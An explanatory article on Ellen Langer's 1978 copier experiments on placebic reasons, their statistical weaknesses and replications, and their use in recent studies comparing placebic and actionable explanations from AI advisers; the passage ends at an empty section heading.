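# Placebic and Actionable Information: Langer's Mindlessness Research and Its Use in Testing AI Explanations

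## What placebic and actionable information are

Placebic information has the form of a reason but tells the hearer nothing new. Ellen Langer, a psychologist at Harvard University, introduced the term with two colleagues in 1978. Since 2019, researchers have used it to study how people respond to the explanations that artificial intelligence (AI) systems give with their advice. Some of the newest work compares placebic explanations with actionable ones, which contain something the user can apply to later decisions.

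The original example is a request at a university photocopier. Langer, Blank and Chanowitz (1978), in *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action*, had an experimenter approach people who were about to start copying and ask to go first. The experimenter opened with "Excuse me, I have 5 pages" (or 20) and went on in one of three ways:

- "May I use the xerox machine?"
- the same question, followed by "because I have to make copies"
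- the same question, followed by "because I'm in a rush"

Only the last wording gives the listener new information. The listener could not have known that the person was in a rush, and it is relevant to deciding whether to let them go first. Someone who walks up to a copier with a handful of pages and asks to use it obviously wants to make copies, so the second wording conveys no more than the bare question. But it has the grammar of a justification, and Langer wanted to know whether people respond to that grammar or to the meaning of the words.

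Langer's group called this last kind of reason, one that adds something relevant, "real" information in the paper's text and "sufficient" information in its results table.

The distinction applies fairly easily to software. For *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019) built a mock-up of a phone app that recommends meals. One version asked for personal details with the line "We need these details because they are necessary for the algorithm". This explanation is placebic because anyone filling in a form for an app assumes that the app needs the answers. Another version gave real information about what happens to the user's data, explaining that the algorithm would use the details to work out calorie and nutrient needs and build a meal plan to fit them.

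Shymanski, Brue and Sen, AI researchers at the University of Tulsa, introduced "actionable" into the contrast in *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025). They define an actionable explanation as one that offers relevant and potentially new information that the person can use on their own in future. In their study, chess learners saw recommended moves with a short explanation beside them. The placebic explanation for one puzzle was "This move is the most advantageous", which the learners already knew because the program always recommended the best move. The actionable explanation was "This forks the king and rook with your pawn". In a fork, one piece attacks two others at once, and a learner who understands the idea can look for another fork in the next position.

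A colleague at the copier would give actionable information by saying, "Use the machine upstairs, because this one jams on anything over ten pages." The listener can act on that today and again next month. "I'm in a rush" is real information but gives the listener nothing to apply later, and the meal app's account of its algorithm would not help anyone plan a dinner without the app. Actionable explanations are therefore a narrower class than real ones, and a finding about one class may not hold for the other.

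"Actionable" also has an older, narrower meaning in explainable AI, the field that tries to make AI systems understandable to people. There it usually describes explanations that identify things a user can change. For example, a bank's system might tell a rejected applicant that they would have got the loan with less debt, which is more useful than telling them that they would have got it if they were younger. The Tulsa group's second study, Shymanski, Brue and Sen's *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025), acknowledges this usage but widens it to include any explanation that gives new information about how the model decides. The pairing of actionable with placebic explanations was new in 2025.

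Whether a sentence is placebic depends on who hears it. *Metrics for Explainable AI* (Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues, 2018) argues that whether a statement counts as an explanation depends on what the user needs and already knows, and is not a property of the statement itself. A strong chess player sees the fork before reading about it, and so learns no more from the actionable text than from the placebic one. A placebic explanation is also different from a false one. The algorithm really does need a form to be filed, but the user gains nothing from reading that. Shymanski and colleagues treat random, misleading and false explanations as a separate matter.

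*Beyond Satisfaction* at first loosely describes placebic explanations as ones that "fail to improve understanding". This describes their effect, whereas Langer's sense of the term concerns only their content. The content-based definition lets experiments test whether placebic explanations improve understanding, which would be impossible if failing to do so were part of the definition.

Langer was interested in mindlessness, by which she meant acting on the familiar form of a situation without attending to its relevant content. A script is a learned sequence of events that familiar cues trigger. The script her group proposed for the copier amounts to "favour plus reason, so comply". *Mindful Learning* (Langer, 2000) gives the example of braking on a slippery road. Many drivers once learned to pump the brakes and still do it in cars with antilock brakes, where they should press down firmly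 and hold.

### AI advice and its four outcomes

In most of the AI experiments, an AI system recommends an answer and a person makes the final choice. The recommendation is the advice. The explanation is whatever the system adds as a reason for the advice, such as a sentence, a list of the factors it used, or sometimes a highlighted image.

Eiband and colleagues suggested testing an explanation on three groups of users, who receive the advice with the explanation, with a placebic explanation, or alone. Without the placebic group, researchers cannot separate the effect of the explanation's content from any effect of receiving an explanation at all. Suppose, with invented figures, that average trust on a seven-point scale is 4.0 with no explanation, 4.6 with a placebic one and 4.8 with an informative one. The presence effect, the difference between receiving a placebic explanation and receiving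 none, is 0.6. The content effect, the difference between an informative explanation and a placebic one, is 0.2. Researchers who left out the placebic group would see a gain of 0.8 and probably credit all of it to the content.

Trust is only one of the things an explanation might change.

**Trust** is an attitude. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, describe it as the expectation that a system will help its user in an uncertain situation. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) stresses the accompanying willingness to be vulnerable. Researchers mostly measure trust with questionnaires. For example, users of the meal app rated their agreement with "I trust the algorithm and its recommendations".

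**Satisfaction** is the user's own rating of the system or its explanations, but the term is used loosely. Hoffman and colleagues define explanation satisfaction as the degree to which users feel that they understand the system, while one of the statements in *Beyond Satisfaction* is "I enjoyed the AI agent". A person could enjoy using an agent without feeling that they understand it, or the reverse.

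**Reliance** is the behaviour of following the advice in a final decision. More reliance is not always better because, as Biswas and Lin (2026) note in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, appropriate reliance depends on the accuracy of the advice. It means following the advice when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong. Accepting wrong advice is over-reliance, and rejecting right advice is under-reliance. Measuring reliance takes care, since a user who agrees with the system might have given the same answer without it. Experimenters can address this by asking for an answer both before and after showing the advice, and most of the studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed had people decide in steps.

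**Performance without help** is what the user can do once the advice is no longer available. Scores achieved with the advice on screen are a poor measure of this because users can simply copy it. The chess study therefore gave people up to ten practice puzzles with recommendations and then five without. *Beyond Satisfaction* used the same design to test how people chose the age at which to claim a US Social Security pension, with ten practice cases followed by ten test cases in which nobody received an explanation.

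The same person can score high on some of these outcomes and low on others. Ruth, an invented user, is 61 and has to decide when to claim her Social Security pension. She can start at any age from 62 to 70, and starting later brings larger monthly payments but fewer of them. An AI adviser recommends 70 and adds that this age will give her the highest total for someone with her details. Ruth finds the explanation clear and courteous and rates it six out of seven. She rates her trust in the system only three out of seven because she has doubts about computers and money, but she has no better idea and settles on 70. The advice is wrong because the system assumed that she would live to 95, when she has a serious heart condition that makes claiming early the better choice. A month later her brother asks how he should think about his own pension, and she doesn't know what to tell him.

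Ruth is satisfied with the explanation but has learned nothing from it. She doesn't trust the advice very much, yet she relies on it too heavily. The explanation would still have scored well on a questionnaire about it. If the adviser had written that she should claim late because she has a long life ahead of her, she could have caught the mistake, and she would have had a rule of thumb to pass on to her brother. Only experiments can show whether real users make that kind of check.

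### The statistics in plain words

A control group is a group of participants whom researchers treat like the others except for the one thing under study. Researchers assign participants to groups at random, so that differences in skill or mood roughly even out. Studies in this area often have two control groups, one that gets no explanation and one that gets a placebic explanation. When researchers report that an explanation "worked", it matters a good deal which group they compared it with.

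Even with random groups, averages vary by luck. The standard error estimates how far an average would typically stray from the true value if the researchers repeated the study with new participants. People often confuse it with the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual scores spread. The standard error is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of participants, so quadrupling the size of a group only halves the standard error. For yes-or-no outcomes, such as granting a favour, small groups give very imprecise estimates. If three quarters of all people would say yes, the share in a group of 15 has a standard error of about 11 percentage points, and two such groups can easily differ by 15 points through luck.

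Researchers use a significance test to judge whether a difference is too large to put down to luck of this sort. They usually summarize the result with the *p*-value, which is the probability of getting data at least as extreme as those observed if there were no difference. By convention, they call a result significant when *p* is below 0.05. A significant result is not necessarily large or important. It is also a mistake to read *p* as the probability that there is no difference, and *Improving statistical reporting in psychology* lists this misreading among the severe and widespread ones.

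A non-significant result does not prove that two groups are the same. Halsey (2025) explains in *Saying 'no' with confidence* that the calculation starts by assuming there is no difference, so it cannot also be evidence for that assumption. Suppose 50 people rate placebic explanations and 50 others rate actionable ones on a seven-point scale, with a standard deviation of 1.5 in each group. The standard error of the difference between the two averages is 0.3. If the actionable group's average is 0.4 points higher, *p* is about 0.19, which is not significant. But the data fit a true difference of zero as well as one of nearly a full point, so it remains unclear whether the two kinds of explanation differ.

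To argue that two groups are practically the same, researchers need an equivalence test. They first set a margin, the smallest difference they would care about. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, explains the common version for psychologists, which uses two one-sided tests. One tests whether the data rule out a difference above the upper margin, and the other tests whether they rule out a difference below the lower margin. If both succeed, the researchers can conclude that any remaining difference is too small to matter. An equivalent method is to check whether the 90% confidence interval, a range of differences compatible with the data, lies entirely inside the margins.

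If the margin is half a point, the 50-person groups above fail the test because their interval runs from about −0.1 to 0.9. Groups of 400 with an observed difference of 0.1 would pass because their interval would run from roughly −0.1 to 0.3. Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026) point out in *Beyond "Non-Significant" Results* that in very large samples a difference can be both significant and within the margin. Such a difference is probably real but too small to matter.

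The conclusion depends on the margin, and there is no universal rule for choosing it. Tomek and colleagues ask authors to state it prominently and justify it. Shymanski and colleagues used half a point for the seven-point ratings in their Social Security study. Anyone who thinks a difference of a third of a point matters would want a narrower margin, which requires more participants.

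## The 1978 field experiments and Langer's account of mindlessness

Most social psychologists of the 1970s explained people's behavior by working out what they had been thinking. The dominant approach, attribution theory, treated people as acting rationally on their beliefs. Langer recalls in *Mindfulness*, a Harvard Magazine profile of her, that others in the field studied the different ways people think, while she asked "whether, and on which occasions, we might not be thinking at all".

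Langer and colleagues accepted that people can think, but questioned how often they do so outside the laboratory. They suspected that laboratory studies were poorly suited to answering this question, because people who know a psychologist is watching may become self-conscious and drop their usual habits. Researchers would then draw conclusions from thoughtful subjects about people who usually act without much thought. The group's three experiments took place in ordinary settings, one with spoken requests and two with written ones.

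### Where the idea of a script came from

Langer had already studied the wording of requests with the psychologist Robert Abelson in 1972. Propaganda for Change's *Getting someone to do your dirty work* (2014), a student summary from the University of Warwick, describes their two experiments. In the first, a woman working with the researchers pretended to have hurt her knee and asked passers-by to make a phone call for her. She began either with her own trouble ("My knee is killing me") or with the listener ("Would you do something for me?"). She asked some people to call her husband for a lift, which the researchers considered a legitimate favour, and others to tell her employer that she would be late, which sounded more like an excuse. Starting with the knee more than doubled compliance when the call was to her husband. Starting with the listener worked better when the call was to her employer,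 though only half of those people agreed.

In the second experiment, she asked people to post a letter for her, saying she had to either catch a train or go to Macy's, a department store. Across both sentence orders, 67.5% agreed when she mentioned the train and 32.5% when she mentioned Macy's.

Langer and colleagues later cited the 1972 work as a sign that success in asking a favour depends on the syntax of the request and not on its specific content. The order of the sentences did matter, but so did the reason. Requests that mentioned the train succeeded more often than those that mentioned Macy's, by 35 percentage points, and this gap needs explaining if people ignore the content of reasons. The 1978 paper contains a possible explanation. The researchers thought people would start to weigh reasons once a favour took some effort, as posting a stranger's letter does.

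Abelson later developed the idea of a script with Roger Schank, an AI researcher. *Scripts in Memory for Text* (Bower, Black and Turner, 1979) describes a script as a person's general knowledge of how a routine situation goes. The restaurant script, for example, has props such as a menu and a bill, roles such as customer and waiter, conditions for starting (the customer is hungry and has money) and a series of scenes from entering to leaving. People agree closely about such routines. When 33 Stanford students listed what people do at a restaurant, they mentioned 730 actions in total, only four of which no other student mentioned.

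Scripts of this kind help people understand what others leave unsaid. If a story says that John went to a restaurant, ordered lasagna, paid and left, readers assume that he ate. In experiments by Bower and colleagues, readers tended to remember unstated steps as if the text had stated them. However, they remembered events that got in the way of a character's goal better than routine steps, so a script does not stop people from noticing when something departs from the routine.

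The 1978 paper uses "script" in a narrower sense than Abelson does. In a note at the end, the researchers explain that Abelson's scripts allow for a range of mental activity, whereas theirs imply relatively little. To avoid confusion, they ask readers to take "script" to mean "mindlessness". This is a bolder claim than Abelson's, because a script in this sense takes the place of thinking. Abelson's scripts are knowledge that a person can use while thinking hard, for instance to plan an evening out.

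### The copier experiment

The subjects were 120 adults, 68 men and 52 women, who came to use the copying machine at the Graduate Center of the City University of New York. The experimenter sat at a library table with a view of the machine. When someone had put their pages on the machine and was about to pay, the experimenter walked over and asked to go first. Each subject heard, at random, the request alone, the request with a placebic reason ("because I have to make copies") or the request with a real reason ("because I'm in a rush"). The experimenter did not approach anyone when there was a queue, and left at least five minutes between subjects.

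A woman who did not know the hypotheses ran half of the sessions, and a man who knew them ran the rest. More people said yes to her than to him. The design cannot show why, since the two differed in sex, knowledge of the hypotheses and presumably manner. The researchers found no sign that the effect of the wording differed between the two experimenters, so they combined the results.

The experimenter had either 5 or 20 pages to copy, but the size of the favour also depended on how many pages the subject had. After each encounter the experimenter went back to the table and counted the copies the subject made. The favour counted as small if the subject had more pages than the experimenter, and big if the subject had fewer. Letting someone with 20 pages go first was therefore a small favour for a person with 50 pages, while letting someone with 5 go first was a big favour for a person with 2.

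The size of the favour therefore depended partly on how much the person was copying, which the researchers did not control. People with long copying jobs were more likely to end up in the small-favour group, and they may have differed from people with a page or two in other ways, such as how much time they had set aside. Comparisons between the three wordings are safer because the researchers assigned the wordings at random.

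The table shows the proportion of people who agreed, with the number of people in each group in brackets.

| | Request only | Placebic reason | Real reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small favour | .60 (15) | .93 (15) | .94 (16) |
| Big favour | .24 (25) | .24 (25) | .42 (24) |

For small favours, the presence effect was 33 percentage points and the content effect was practically zero, since 14 of 15 people agreed after the placebic reason and 15 of 16 after the real one. For big favours, the placebic reason did not raise agreement above the bare request, with 6 of 25 people agreeing in each group, but the real reason raised it by about 18 points.

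The argument for mindlessness depends mostly on this reversal. With small and large favours combined, 37.5% of people agreed to the bare request, 50% after the placebic reason and 62.5% after the real one. Those figures alone would suggest that people respond equally to being given a reason and to its content. The evidence for mindlessness comes from splitting the data by the size of the favour, which the researchers say they had planned.

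The pattern is better supported for small favours than for big ones. The planned comparison of the two reasons with no reason was significant at the 0.05 level for small favours, but for big favours the comparison of the real reason with the other two wordings was not (*p* between 0.05 and 0.10). The close match between .93 and .94 is also weaker evidence than it seems, because when 14 of 15 people already agree after hearing an empty reason, a real one has almost no room to do better. The statistician Andrew Gelman, in *mindlessness in the interpretation of a study on mindlessness* (2024), considers even the overall gain from the empty reason, 12.5 points with a standard error of 11, too uncertain to expect it to replicate.

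Real and ridiculous reasons produced equal compliance only when the favour was small. Later retellings often leave out the big favours, as when Harvard Magazine reports that people were equally compliant whether the reason was real or ridiculous.

### How an empty reason could work

Langer and colleagues derived different predictions from two accounts of how listeners process a request. If listeners take in what the words mean, the placebic reason should produce no more compliance than the bare request, because it adds no information, while the real reason might produce more. But if listeners follow the script "Favor X + Reason Y → Comply", both kinds of reason should work equally well, and better than the bare request.

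According to the script account, people hear many small requests over the years, and most come with a reason. The reason is presumably good enough nearly every time, so checking it seldom changes their answer. They learn to ignore the exact words and respond to a few regular cues, which in the copier experiment are a minor favour and a clause that sounds like a justification. When both cues are present, they say yes automatically. If the justification is missing, the pattern is incomplete and the automatic yes does not follow. The account is less clear about what happens then, and 9 of the 15 people who heard the small request without a reason agreed anyway.

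The researchers distinguished between people ignoring information because it is irrelevant and ignoring it because they believe they already know it. They used "mindlessness" to mean the second. The listener has heard many requests with the same structure and assumes this one is the same.

They also described the placebic reason as redundant in the sense of information theory, the mathematical study of communication that Claude Shannon founded at Bell Telephone Laboratories. Weaver (1949), in *Recent Contributions to The Mathematical Theory of Communication*, explains that information in this theory depends less on the message someone sends than on the messages they could have sent. It measures how open the choice of message was. With 16 equally likely messages to choose from, the amount is the base-2 logarithm of 16, or 4 bits. When some messages are likelier than others, the measure is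 Shannon's entropy, which for a yes-or-no question is

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p),

where p is the probability of a yes. The highest possible value for such a question is 1 bit, when yes and no are equally likely. Principia Cybernetica Web's *Redundancy* defines redundancy as one minus the ratio of the actual uncertainty to this maximum.

Invented figures show how this applies at the copier. Suppose the listener is 99% sure that a person who asks to use the machine wants to make copies. The uncertainty about that question is then 0.08 bits and the redundancy is 0.92, so the listener learns almost nothing from being told the answer. Suppose also that one in four people at the copier is in a rush. The uncertainty about whether this person is in a rush is 0.81 bits and the redundancy is only 0.19, so hearing the answer is informative.

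The listener's knowledge of routines nearly settles the first question. Just as readers infer that John ate his lasagna, people at a copier infer that someone with a stack of paper wants copies. A script in Abelson's sense therefore explains why the placebic reason adds no information. A script in the 1978 sense is supposed to explain why people comply anyway. According to the researchers, the words are redundant as information but necessary to the script, because without them the request has the wrong form.

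Redundancy is only part of the difference between placebic and real reasons. Weaver warns that information in this technical sense "must not be confused with meaning". A bizarre reason is highly informative by Shannon's measure because nobody expects it. Yet Langer told Harvard Magazine that "because an elephant is after me" did not work, although a listener who attended only to grammar would have accepted it. Either the strangeness of the reason interrupted the automatic response, or people check meaning well enough to catch nonsense. The 1978 paper reports no condition with a bizarre reason, so it does not help decide between these explanations.

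According to the paper, people attend to the content of a message when its structure is unfamiliar or when responding takes effort. The copier experiment tested the effect of effort. When the favour was big, people had a motive to consider whether the reason was any good, and the placebic reason lost its advantage.

This second condition shows that even a mindless listener must take in quite a lot. The experimenter began by giving the number of pages, and the listener had to compare that number with their own pile to tell a small favour from a big one. The researchers conceded that some information has to get through for a script to start, but claimed that it can be minimal and not necessarily the most useful information available.

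### Pointless letters and memos

The other two experiments used no placebic reasons. The researchers sent people messages that had no sensible purpose and varied how closely the form of the message matched what the recipient was used to. They assumed that anyone who thought about such a message would not reply, so more replies to familiar-looking messages than to unfamiliar ones would suggest that people were responding to the form.

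For Experiment 2, the researchers mailed five questions to 40 doctors from the Manhattan Yellow Pages and 40 people from the ordinary telephone directory. One question asked whether the subway or the bus was more enjoyable. The cover letter had no letterhead, and the reply envelope was addressed to a post office box. The letter either requested or demanded a reply, and was either signed "George L. Lewis" or unsigned. The researchers considered signed requests and unsigned demands the familiar forms. They expected familiarity to affect only the doctors, who they assumed had more experience of written communication. The post office returned two letters, which left 78 people.

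Among the doctors, 55% (11 of 20) replied to a letter in a familiar form and 32% (6 of 19) replied to one in an unfamiliar form. In the directory group, 20% (4 of 20) replied to the familiar form and 37% (7 of 19) to the unfamiliar one. The difference between the doctors who received familiar letters and everyone else was statistically significant.

The directory group, by contrast, tended to reply more often to the forms that were supposed to be unfamiliar. The researchers concluded that they had guessed the familiar forms correctly only "for people like ourselves". They suggested that many people in the directory group were probably office workers, and that a manager writing to staff is more likely to send a signed order or an unsigned request. This is plausible, but they thought of it after seeing the results. If researchers can decide afterwards which form was familiar to whom, the script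 account can fit almost any pattern of replies.

Langer and colleagues addressed this problem in Experiment 3 by first finding out what was familiar. They collected 83 memos from the wastepaper baskets of 20 secretaries at the Graduate Center, and 68% were unsigned requests, such as "Please make 20 copies of this". They then sent 40 secretaries there a memo through the interoffice mail whose only instruction was to return it to Room 238. The building had no Room 238, and the mailroom staff set the returned memos aside for the researchers. As in the second experiment, the memo was worded as a request or a demand, and it was either signed, this time by "John Lewis", or had only a code number at the bottom.

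Nine of the ten secretaries (90%) who received an unsigned request sent it back, compared with 18 of the 30 (60%) who received one of the other forms of the message. The next table gives the replies in both experiments by message form.

| | Doctors | Directory group | Secretaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed request | 7 of 10 | 2 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Unsigned request | 3 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
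| Signed demand | 3 of 9 | 4 of 9 | 6 of 10 |
| Unsigned demand | 4 of 10 | 2 of 10 | 5 of 10 |

Most of the doctors' extra replies came from the signed request. The unsigned demand, which was supposed to be just as familiar to them, did little better than the two unfamiliar forms. Doctors may simply answer polite, signed letters. The researchers had included the directory group to rule out mere politeness, and only 2 of 10 people in that group answered the same letter. But groups of nine or ten are too small to show whether politeness explains the doctors' replies.

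The memo experiment is the better test because the researchers established what was familiar before they sent any memos. Its statistical support is still weak. The reported *t* of 1.78 with 38 degrees of freedom is significant at the 0.05 level only in a one-sided test, which is defensible because the researchers had predicted the direction of the difference, but is a lenient standard.

It is also doubtful that the secretaries returned the memo without thinking. A secretary who thought about an odd memo might well decide that sending it back was quicker than finding out what it was for, and safer than ignoring someone who may be important. More than half of the secretaries returned the memo even when its form was unfamiliar, which should have made them think. The copier experiment is better designed in this respect, because its placebic and bare requests differ only by a few words that add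 no information. Any difference in compliance between them must therefore come from those words or from chance.

### What the subjects may have been thinking

None of the three experiments measured attention. The researchers counted who complied and inferred what people had attended to. They acknowledged that this inference was weak, since their results might show only that subjects "are not thinking about what one thinks they are thinking about". For example, a person at the copier could ignore the reason given while thinking about lunch or deciding whether the stranger looked pleasant.

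The claim therefore has a weaker version, that people did not use the relevant content of the message, and a stronger one, that their minds were relatively blank. Langer and colleagues believed that people often deal with one another mindlessly, but they saw no way to test the stronger version, because researchers cannot list and rule out every thought a subject might be having. They left it as a conjecture pending a better method.

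Some of those other thoughts would be sensible. Bower and colleagues mention the convention, described by the philosopher Paul Grice, that speakers should be informative and avoid needless repetition. A listener who expects this might assume that a person who bothers to give a reason must have one, even if they expressed it badly. That listener would agree to a request with a placebic reason after briefly thinking about the speaker.

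Asking the subjects whether they had been mindless would probably not have helped. Langer argues in *Mindful Learning* that nobody can experience being mindless, because noticing it would require mindfulness. Most people therefore believe they are paying attention. If Langer is right, the evidence has to come from behaviour, which can be interpreted in more than one way.

The weaker version is enough for the study of explanations, because a user who accepts an empty explanation while thinking about something else has still failed to check its content. The stronger version matters more for Langer's wider ambitions. The 1978 paper suggests that mindlessness may be the most common mode of social interaction, in which case psychologists would have to revise many of their findings. Three experiments with 238 people in New York could not establish such a general claim.

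The paper nevertheless helped turn psychologists' attention to unconscious processes. The Harvard psychologist Daniel Gilbert wrote in 1989 that Langer "at least rented the theatre" for research on unconscious judgments about other people, though she may not have fully set the stage (quoted in Harvard Magazine).

### From mindlessness to mindfulness

In the 1978 account, mindlessness comes from repetition. In 1981, Chanowitz and Langer added a second cause, which they called premature cognitive commitment. A person may accept one interpretation of information when first encountering it, without considering others, and then not think to revise it later when another would be more useful.

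Langer's abstract for *Matters of mind* (1992) lists three circumstances that encourage people to accept information without question: it is stated in absolute language, it comes from an authority, or it seems irrelevant at the time. As an example of the third, a 20-year-old student might read that people who lose their hearing withdraw from company. The student has no reason to question this, since it concerns other people. Fifty years later the same person, now hard of hearing, may turn down invitations without ever having considered whether the claim had to be true.

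Schools often use absolute language. In *Mindful Learning*, Langer gives the example of a teacher who says that horses are herbivorous. The research behind such a statement shows only what is probably true under the conditions tested, but the pupils hear an unconditional fact and do not think to ask when a horse might eat meat. Langer prefers conditional wording, such as saying that an object "could be" a dog's chew toy rather than that it is one. She has tested in experiments whether this wording helps people find other uses for the object.

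The second route separates mindlessness from habit because a premature commitment can form in one exposure, without the practice a habit needs. In *Matters of mind*, Langer calls this the main difference between mindlessness and related ideas such as habit, overlearning and automatic processing. The abstract also treats mindlessness as separate from whether processing is automatic or controlled. For example, an accountant who concentrates hard on applying last year's tax rules to this year's return is processing the figures in a controlled but mindless way. Langer also allows for processing that is automatic but mindful, though this is harder to picture.

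By 1992 Langer had also changed her view of scripts. The note in the 1978 paper equated scripts with mindlessness, but *Matters of mind* says that people can follow a script either mindlessly or mindfully. This brings Langer closer to Abelson's original idea. It also weakens the inference from the copier experiment, because a person following a familiar routine may be paying attention. To show mindlessness, a researcher now needs evidence that the person missed something relevant.

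Langer calls the opposite state mindfulness. *Mindful Learning* defines it as "the simple act of drawing novel distinctions", which means noticing new things, even about what is already familiar. *Mindfulness* (Langer, 1989), a book for general readers, adds other features, including creating new categories, welcoming new information and seeing more than one view. A mindful person at the copier might notice that the stranger's reason was not much of a reason, or that the stranger had only a few pages and would be done in a minute, so mindfulness does not necessarily lead to refusal.

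In Harvard Magazine, Langer tells a favourite anecdote about a cashier who noticed that Langer's credit card was unsigned. The cashier asked her to sign the card and then the receipt, and carefully compared the two signatures. The comparison looked like a security check, but it could not have caught a thief, who would have signed both. The cashier was following a rule that made sense for cards signed before the purchase.

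Many people now associate mindfulness with meditation, which plays no part in Langer's version. Langer told the Harvard Gazette (2018) that people meditate to become mindful afterwards, whereas noticing new things is itself mindful. *Psychology's own mindfulness* (2019), a history of Langer's concept, describes it as "indigenous" to academic psychology and traces it to the theoretical interests of the 1970s. Most other research on mindfulness has different origins and goals.

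Psychologists still disagree about how closely Langer's concept of mindfulness is related to the one from the meditation tradition. In 2025 Chems-Maarif and colleagues proposed a definition of mindfulness based on Buddhist and psychological sources and left Langer's concept out. They relied on a study of 399 undergraduates, in which answers to a questionnaire based on Langer's concept clustered separately from answers to questions in the meditation tradition. Aungle and Pagnini (2026), in *Reconsidering the Exclusion of Langerian Mindfulness*, object that this is weak evidence, because two questionnaires can measure related ideas with different questions, and because the parts of the meditation-based questionnaire also correlate poorly with one another among people who do not meditate. They disclose that they have both worked with Langer, and they do not claim that the two concepts are the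 same. The dispute has little bearing on the 1978 experiments, which used no questionnaire to measure mindfulness.

Langer's view of mindlessness became more negative over the years. The 1978 paper is fairly neutral. It grants that tuning out the world can be troublesome but suggests that it may also be "an achievement" that deserves study as such. By 2000, in *Mindful Learning*, Langer was describing the harm from mindlessness as vast and crediting mindfulness with better memory, fewer accidents and longer life. These much larger claims need their own evidence. Langer's best-known study of ageing, in which elderly men spent a week living as if it were 1959, had never appeared in a professional journal when Harvard Magazine profiled her.

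Other psychologists, including John Bargh and Tanya Chartrand, have defended mindlessness as a way to save limited mental resources for things that need them. In *Mindful Learning*, Langer concedes that this might be true but asks what people lose by it, and points again to drivers who pump antilock brakes. At the copier, someone who let a stranger with five pages go first lost only a minute or so, and would have lost the same minute if the reason had been a good one. Failing to check a reason does more harm when the reason is the only thing that could have revealed a mistake.

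## Whether the copier result holds up

The copier experiment is the best-known evidence that people respond to the form of a reason and ignore its content, but it involved few people. Of the 120 people in the experiment, only five more agreed when given the placebic reason than when given no reason, and another five agreed when given the real reason. The claim that a placebic reason works as well as a real one is based on the 46 people who heard a small request.

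### What the numbers can support

Gelman, who doubted that the overall gain from the empty reason would replicate, also looked at the small favours separately. There the placebic reason raised agreement from 0.60 to 0.93, a gain of 0.33. The variance of a proportion *p* in a group of *n* people is *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*, and the variances of separate groups add up, so the standard error of the gain is

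√(0.60 × 0.40/15 + 0.93 × 0.07/15) = 0.14.

The gain is a little over twice its standard error, which is just enough for significance. If 13 of the 15 people had agreed instead of 14, the gain would have been 0.27 with a standard error of 0.15, which is not significant. The standard error formula is also unreliable when nearly everyone in a group says yes. Fisher's exact test, which suits small samples better, gives a *p*-value of 0.08 for the actual result.

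Langer and colleagues got a firmer result by combining the two groups that were given a reason, in which 29 of 31 people agreed, and comparing them with the group that heard only the request. This is fairly good evidence that giving some reason helped with small favours, but weaker evidence about the effect of the empty reason alone.

The mindlessness argument also requires the empty reason to help more with small favours than with big ones. Statisticians call this an interaction because the effect of one factor depends on another. The gain was 0.33 for small favours and zero for big ones, so the interaction is also 0.33. But this estimate includes the uncertainty of four groups. The gain for small favours has a variance of 0.0203, and the bare and placebic requests for a big favour each add 0.0073. Gelman's standard error for the interaction is the square root of the total, or 0.19.

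The 95% confidence interval for the interaction runs from about −3 to 70 percentage points, so the data are compatible with anything from no interaction to a very large one. Researchers would need about 200 people across these four groups to have an 80% chance of detecting an interaction of 33 points, but the 1978 experiment had only 80. If the true interaction were half as large, they would need about 800.

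The 1978 paper reports that wording, favour size and experimenter each affected compliance, but reports no significant interaction between wording and favour size. The researchers tested the effect of wording separately for small and big favours. A significant result for one and a non-significant result for the other do not show that the effect of wording depends on favour size.

Even the overall effect of wording is borderline. The paper reports *F*(2, 108) = 3.02 with *p* below 0.05, but that *F*, which compares the variation between groups with the variation within them, corresponds to a *p* of 0.053.

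Gelman's broader worry is that a small study allows many possible comparisons, and that only a very large difference can reach significance in any of them. Significant results from such studies therefore tend to exaggerate the true effect. The 1978 researchers had planned their main comparisons, which answers part of this objection. Gelman says that such noisy data can't provide strong evidence for their claim, but he doesn't say that the claim is false.

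### Selfish reasons

Some later evidence bears more directly on whether listeners take in what a reason means. In *Mindlessness or mindfulness* (1985), Valerie Folkes repeated the copier experiment with two new kinds of reason. Some were controllable, meaning the speaker could do something about them ("because I don't want to wait"), and others were uncontrollable ("because I feel really sick").

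In the first study, with 82 people, requests with a controllable reason got less compliance than requests with an uncontrollable one. In the second and third, with 42 and 96 people, controllable reasons also got less compliance than the requests from the 1978 experiment, and neither study reproduced the original pattern. In the fourth, Folkes gave 69 undergraduates instructions intended to make them think harder about the requests. Their pattern of compliance also suggested careful processing.

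"I don't want to wait" has the same grammar as "I have to make copies" and is almost as empty, because anyone who asks to go first would rather not wait. A listener who notices only that someone has asked a favour and given a reason should treat the two alike. But the selfish reason also conveys that the speaker probably has no better one, and a listener has to understand the words to notice that.

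Folkes's stronger evidence is the finding that selfish reasons do worse. The failure to reproduce the original pattern is less informative, because the second study spread 42 people over several wordings and could easily have missed a real effect with such small groups. The 1978 experiment could have exaggerated an effect for the same reason.

Langer, Chanowitz and Blank replied in the same journal in 1985. They saw nothing in the results to change their position, which they summarized as "People are sometimes mindful and sometimes not." They thought the larger task was to specify better when mindlessness is likely.

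Taken alone, the summary fits any result, because listeners can be called mindless if an empty reason works and mindful if it fails. But the 1978 paper made a more definite prediction, that an unfamiliar message makes people think only if the unfamiliarity is in its structure rather than its meaning. Replacing one "because" clause with another changes only the meaning, so for a small favour, "because I don't want to wait" should work as well as "because I'm in a rush".

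An experiment could refute that prediction, and Folkes's results count against it to the extent that the favours were small. A defender of the theory might answer that such a blunt reason is unfamiliar and so makes the listener pay attention, as the reason about the elephant presumably did. This answer works only if meaning counts as part of structure, and the theory then predicts very little.

*Matters of mind* gives Langer's later definition, in which a mindless person is oblivious to what is new in a situation. This definition suggests a better test, which would check for mindlessness separately from compliance. Researchers could ask people, a moment after they step aside, what reason the stranger gave. If they could repeat the reason and say that it was a poor one, mindlessness would not explain why they complied. If they could not repeat it, the result would be harder to interpret, since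 people also forget things they paid attention to.

### Thoughtful ways to say yes

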